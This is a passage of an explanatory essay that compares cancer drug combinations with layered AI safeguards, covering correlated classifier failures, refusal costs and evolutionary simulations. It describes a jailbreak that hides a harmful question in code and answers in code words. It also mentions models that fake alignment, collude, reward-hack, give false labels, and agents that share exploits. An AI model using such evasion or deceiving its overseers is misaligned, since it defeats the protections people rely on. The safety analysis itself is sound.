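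The pilot's growth estimates are also inconclusive. Sensitive cells grew by 1.56% a day and resistant ones by 0.91%. The first figure comes from PSA levels before treatment, and the second from men whose cancer had progressed on continuous abiraterone. Resistance itself may slow growth, but the difference could also reflect a more crowded tumour or cells that release less PSA.

West and colleagues report that, in theory, adaptive dosing can outperform higher doses even when resistant cells have no fitness disadvantage. The last column of the table above shows why. With α_RS at 1, a sensitive cell holds back resistant cells only as much as another resistant cell would. Competition for space is still enough to slow resistant cells, which grow at 59% of their maximum rate alongside 4,000 sensitive cells and at 99% when there are none. A fitness disadvantage helps because it can make resistant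 cells decline during pauses in treatment, so each cycle undoes some of the resistance that built up under treatment.

Experiments have found that resistance puts cells at a disadvantage for some drugs but not for others. West and colleagues cite one study in which cells resistant to a drug that blocks cell division grew less well than sensitive cells, both in culture and in mice. In another, cells resistant to alectinib, the drug that Pressley and colleagues gave their mice, outcompeted the sensitive cells they came from.

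## Which lessons carry over to layered safeguards for AI

Doctors combine cancer drugs in the hope that no cell survives them all, and AI developers combine safeguards for much the same reason. A company might train a model to refuse harmful requests, screen what users type and check each answer before anyone sees it. This is *defence in depth*, which means using several safeguards so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm.

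Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three safeguards misses 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose that one request in twenty defeats all three, perhaps because it is in a language that none of them handles well. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, half of it in this shared group and half elsewhere. The joint rate becomes

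5% + 95% × (5/95)³ ≈ 5.01%

*Correlated failure* means that several safeguards fail on the same cases, which removes much of the benefit of having several. If each safeguard misses 10% of cases, the combined miss rate can be fifty times higher when failures are correlated than when they are independent. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal this difference.

Cross-resistance limits a drug combination in the same way. In the billion-cell tumour, making each drug ten times better still left the 10 cells that resisted both. For the safeguards, eliminating every separate miss would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.01% to 5%. A fourth safeguard that caught half of the shared misses would halve the joint rate, even if it caught nothing else.

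A tumour contains cross-resistant cells only by chance, whereas attackers look for requests that get past every layer. The 5% describes a fixed collection of requests, but an attacker who finds one that works can keep sending it.

### How far real safeguards overlap

Most safeguards probably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate of two safeguards as

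p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two safeguards that each miss 10% have a joint rate of 1% if ρ is 0 and 4.6% if ρ is 0.4.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test used 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. Two AI judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed more on its own (13.4%), but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent failures. Using judges from different companies brought no clear advantage.

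Improving one safeguard may not improve the whole system. Extra rules for cloud systems lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but when the rules were combined with any three judges, just as many actions got through as before. The judges had already caught nearly everything that the new rules caught.

These results don't establish that rules and judges fail independently, because only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge in that pair, and nobody was trying to evade them. The original rules missed 53% of actions of unfamiliar kinds, so a safeguard can be weak even if it fails differently from the others. It is also unclear why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge, but Yang's estimates of how much this explains range from 32% to 62%. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists it as an open question whether the layers around AI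 agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025) asked the same question about whole approaches to AI safety in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from another AI in RLAIF, and from a less capable supervisor in weak-to-strong training. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes activity inside the network, as in the experiments on refusal directions. In iterated amplification, a person splits a task among weaker AIs, and their combined work helps train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing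 goals of its own.

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
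| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Safety training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | – |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses. They are also the easiest techniques to add to current models, so a developer who chooses techniques for convenience may get little extra protection from combining them. Debate and representation engineering share only the last weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. It is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

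Dung and Mai based these judgements on their own reasoning about published work, not on experiments, and describe them as exploratory. Some of the judgements are inconsistent. They say that in iterated amplification, AIs working on separate subtasks might deceive people or collude, but in their table they mark the technique as safe from both.

Two techniques that share a weakness also do not necessarily fail on the same cases. Both could generalise badly but in different situations, in which case each might catch some of the other's failures. The analysis can help identify which combinations to test, but it cannot be used to calculate how often both techniques would fail together.

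### What classifiers add to a trained model

The clearest measurements of layering come from Anthropic, which added classifiers to models that already refused most harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to screen the user's prompt and another to screen the answer as the model wrote it. They tested different combinations of safeguards on a sample of the attacks people had tried against the full system.

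About 16% of these attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14% against a safety-trained one. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and then adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low, probably because the attackers had changed their questions to get past the classifiers. The output classifier stopped three quarters of what the input classifier missed, but this does not show whether the two fail independently, because there is no rate for the output classifier alone.

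That version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version and tested it on attacks that used techniques missing from its training data. It cut the success rate of these attacks from 86% to below 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computation.

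A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a gap that the two classifiers shared. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across a long piece of code, so that the prompt looked innocent, and have the model answer in code words, such as calling chemicals food flavourings. The harm could be visible only to someone who read the prompt and the answer together.

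The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. To save money, they then had a small classifier read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe on the model's own internal activity does the first check, and its score also counts towards the final decision. The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

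| System | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

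The single classifier did better than the pair, probably because it caught what both of them missed, much as an EGFR blocker closes the route around a BRAF inhibitor. It was also larger than the old output classifier, which may explain part of the difference.

The ranking of the systems is uncertain because testers found so few flaws. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 queries sent to the last one would have exposed about 3.7 flaws on average, and testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The fall in the amount of computing used is much clearer.

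Cunningham and colleagues also found that the scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. Similarly, Yang found that adding rules to a judge helped more than adding a second judge. Experts have defeated layered systems of this kind, though it took considerable effort.

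An extra stage does not always give the system another chance to catch an attack. When a large classifier sees only what a small one flags, an attack succeeds if it gets past either of them. Suppose the small classifier misses 2% of attacks and the large one independently misses 10%. The system then misses

1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8%

which is worse than using the large classifier alone. Developers therefore set the small classifier to flag exchanges freely, and in the two-stage system it passed on about 10% of traffic. This arrangement saves money but is not defence in depth. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes similar two-stage systems with a cheap probe in front.

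### Wrongful refusals as side effects

Wrongful refusals limit how many safeguards a developer can add, as toxicity limits how many drugs a patient can take. If three filters each wrongly refuse a different 1% of harmless requests, the system refuses 3% of them. To bring the total back to 1%, the developer has to make the filters less sensitive, so they miss more attacks. Doctors face the same trade-off when they lower the doses of drugs to combine them.

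Drugs that damage the same organ are hard to combine, but overlapping side effects are an advantage in filters. If two filters wrongly refuse the same requests, adding the second causes no further wrongful refusals. Two filters therefore combine best when they miss different attacks but wrongly refuse the same harmless requests.

Safeguards can also interact. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an old open model, and tried 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The model refused 8 with no safeguards, 26 with only the strongest one, a separate guard model, and 83 with all seven. On 23 of those 83 prompts, none of the safeguards had caused a refusal individually. One likely cause is that two of the safeguards changed the model's instructions or the prompt, so the rest of the system was responding to different text.

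The extra refusals added little protection. Attackers succeeded on 3.0% of harmful requests against the guard model alone and 2.3% against all seven safeguards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Separate tests of the other six safeguards predicted that attackers would succeed on 47% of requests against those six combined, but they succeeded on 57%. These figures come from small, old models, though they show why developers need to test a combination of safeguards as a whole.

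Computing cost is less like toxicity, since it does no direct harm and engineers can reduce it. The people affected also differ, because a cancer patient accepts side effects for their own benefit, while wrongful refusals affect people who pose no danger. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions.

### Testing adaptive therapy's lessons

A developer who copied adaptive therapy would tolerate some mild misbehaviour to hold back something worse. No one has demonstrated this effect in AI. A model has one set of weights rather than a population of competing cells, and a mild fault does not use up space or nutrients that a serious fault needs.

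Reinforcement learning comes closest, because the probabilities of a model's possible answers add up to 100%. In the earlier invented example, penalising exploit A let exploit B take over, which looks like competitive release. If the developers instead leave A alone, one more round of training lowers B's share from 10% to 5.7%, but it also lowers the share of honest work from 10% to 2.9%, so the model cheats on about 97% of tasks.

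Tolerating an unwanted behaviour would make sense only if the one that replaced it were much worse and nobody could stop both. Unlike doctors, developers can often change the reward so that honest work scores highest. Tolerated cheating might also lead to other bad behaviour, since some models that learned reward hacking became misaligned more broadly.

Pausing treatment doesn't carry over either. Sensitive cells grow back during a break from a drug, but switching off a filter doesn't change the model's weights or make attackers forget the jailbreaks they know.

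Monitoring and adjustment do carry over. Developers can repeat safety tests after every round of training and adjust their safeguards based on the results, as doctors used PSA to time treatment in the abiraterone pilot. They can also keep some tests out of training, much as doctors keep a drug in reserve. A test loses much of its value once developers train on similar examples, as happened in *Teaching Claude Why*. Both practices are justified without the comparison to cancer, because engineers monitor and repair all kinds of systems, and basic statistics explains why a test should differ from the training data.

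The debate over whether resistance weakens cells also has a parallel in AI, where jailbreaks that disguise a request can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. This protects people directly because the attacker gets worse answers, and it doesn't require anything like competition between cells. The large difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

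### Copying, restoring and planning ahead

Developers can save a copy of a model before training and return to it if something goes wrong, whereas doctors cannot restore a tumour to its state before treatment. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R²AI*, include this in a proposal modelled on the immune system. If an AI system crossed a safety limit, developers would halt it, redefine the limit and rebuild from parts they trusted. Sun and colleagues favour continually improving one system over competition within a population. They also warn that biological systems can tolerate individual failures, whereas a single failure of advanced AI might be irreversible. They argue for the method but do not test it.

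Developers can also retrain a model from scratch, for instance after filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. This is expensive, but doctors have no comparable option for a patient who already has cancer.

Copying also has a drawback, because a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model should work on every identical copy. Resistance that evolves in one patient's tumour does not normally reach other patients, so in this respect jailbreaks are more like antibiotic resistance, which spreads between patients.

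An AI model may respond to what it expects developers to do, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it gave false labels in Lynch and colleagues' experiment. Cancer cells do not plan for the next drug, and cancer models with random mutations leave out this kind of response. They also leave out human attackers, who plan ahead.

### Alignment in evolving populations

Competition between populations becomes more plausible when many AI agents interact and the successful ones spread. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated this with 100 farms, each run by an OpenAI model that followed a short list of written principles. Half the farms grew barley and half grew hops, so they had to trade to make beer. Each farm then chose how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in growth.

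In every round, 40 farms died. Farms that had invested more were more likely to replace them and pass on their principles, which puts generous farms at a disadvantage. The agents also revised their own principles, and in about a quarter of farms the simulation had one principle rewritten from scratch. The table shows average results over ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Starting principles | Beer given to humans | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
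|---|---|---|---|
| Give at least half to humans | 2,371 | 13.9% | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that promise less than 40% | 3,412 | 21.6% | 92% |
| Also refuse farms that do not enforce such rules themselves | 3,472 | 26.7% | 76% |
| Enforce strictly only while farms in general are generous | 4,334 | 33.0% | 77% |

Generosity declined under all four sets of principles, but most slowly with flexible enforcement. A simpler mathematical version helps explain why strict enforcement collapses. Let u be the share of farms that are selfish and s the share of beer that enforcers give away. Enforcers refuse to trade with selfish farms, so a selfish farm's growth is proportional to u and an enforcer's to (1 − s)(1 − u). If s is one half, enforcers fall behind once more than a third of farms are selfish. Flexible enforcers avoid this by giving less and trading more freely when they are falling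 behind.

The experiment used real language models, but in an invented economy. Chassang set high rates of death and rewriting to speed up evolution, and let farms read their trading partners' principles. Real agents may pass on ideas more readily than they copy themselves. During an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents shared exploits and goals on a message board, but Chassang says the reports do not suggest that they made full copies of themselves. The simulation does not support adaptive therapy's main lesson either, because well-behaved agents, not mildly selfish ones, held the selfish agents back.

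Chassang also draws lessons from antibiotic resistance, though the simulation does not test them. Doses too weak to stop ordinary bacteria still favour resistant ones, so developers should avoid repeatedly exposing agents to safeguards too weak to contain them. Doctors reserve some antibiotics for when others fail, and developers might likewise reserve their strongest models for monitoring and intervention. Chassang acknowledges that agents, unlike bacteria, can reason ahead.

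The warning about weak doses is in tension with adaptive therapy, which deliberately limits treatment. Biology can suggest opposite policies, and which one to follow depends on what adapts. A model with fixed weights retains nothing after encountering a weak filter, but attackers learn from such encounters, and agents that save and share notes may too.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, used no language models at all. Each simulated model held a set of "beliefs", and each belief had a test score and a true value to the world. Models with higher scores left more descendants. A belief was deceptive if it scored well but did harm. In the simplest version, where both numbers follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

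1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. This share is 25% when ρ is 0, and still about 10% when ρ is 0.8.

In the most elaborate version, making the tests better at detecting true value lowered the final share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Changing the questions over time, on its own, reduced the models' true value. Combining better detection, changing questions and random mutation lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no clear loss in test scores.

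Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough, but the simulation did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Real networks also do not consist of separate beliefs that pass unchanged from one model to the next. The simulation shows how selection based on an imperfect test can preserve harmful traits, but its percentages are not estimates for real models.

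### Training as selective breeding

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. It arguably resembles selective breeding more than natural selection, because developers choose the data, tasks and rewards much as breeders choose which animals reproduce. Dogs are a somewhat reassuring precedent, since breeding made them far easier to live with than wolves.

Gradient descent could be more precise than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear by chance, while gradient descent calculates how to change each weight to make a desired answer more likely. Language models can also represent complex ideas such as human welfare, which a breeder could hardly breed into a dog, but a model that can represent an idea won't necessarily act on it.

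This is an argument by analogy, and experiments on fine-tuning support only part of it. Precise training can change what a model writes without removing the source of the old behaviour, as DPO did with toxicity in GPT-2. Reinforcement learning, like breeding, depends partly on what turns up by chance. Control over the reward helps only if the reward matches what developers want, and reward hacking shows that this is hard to achieve.
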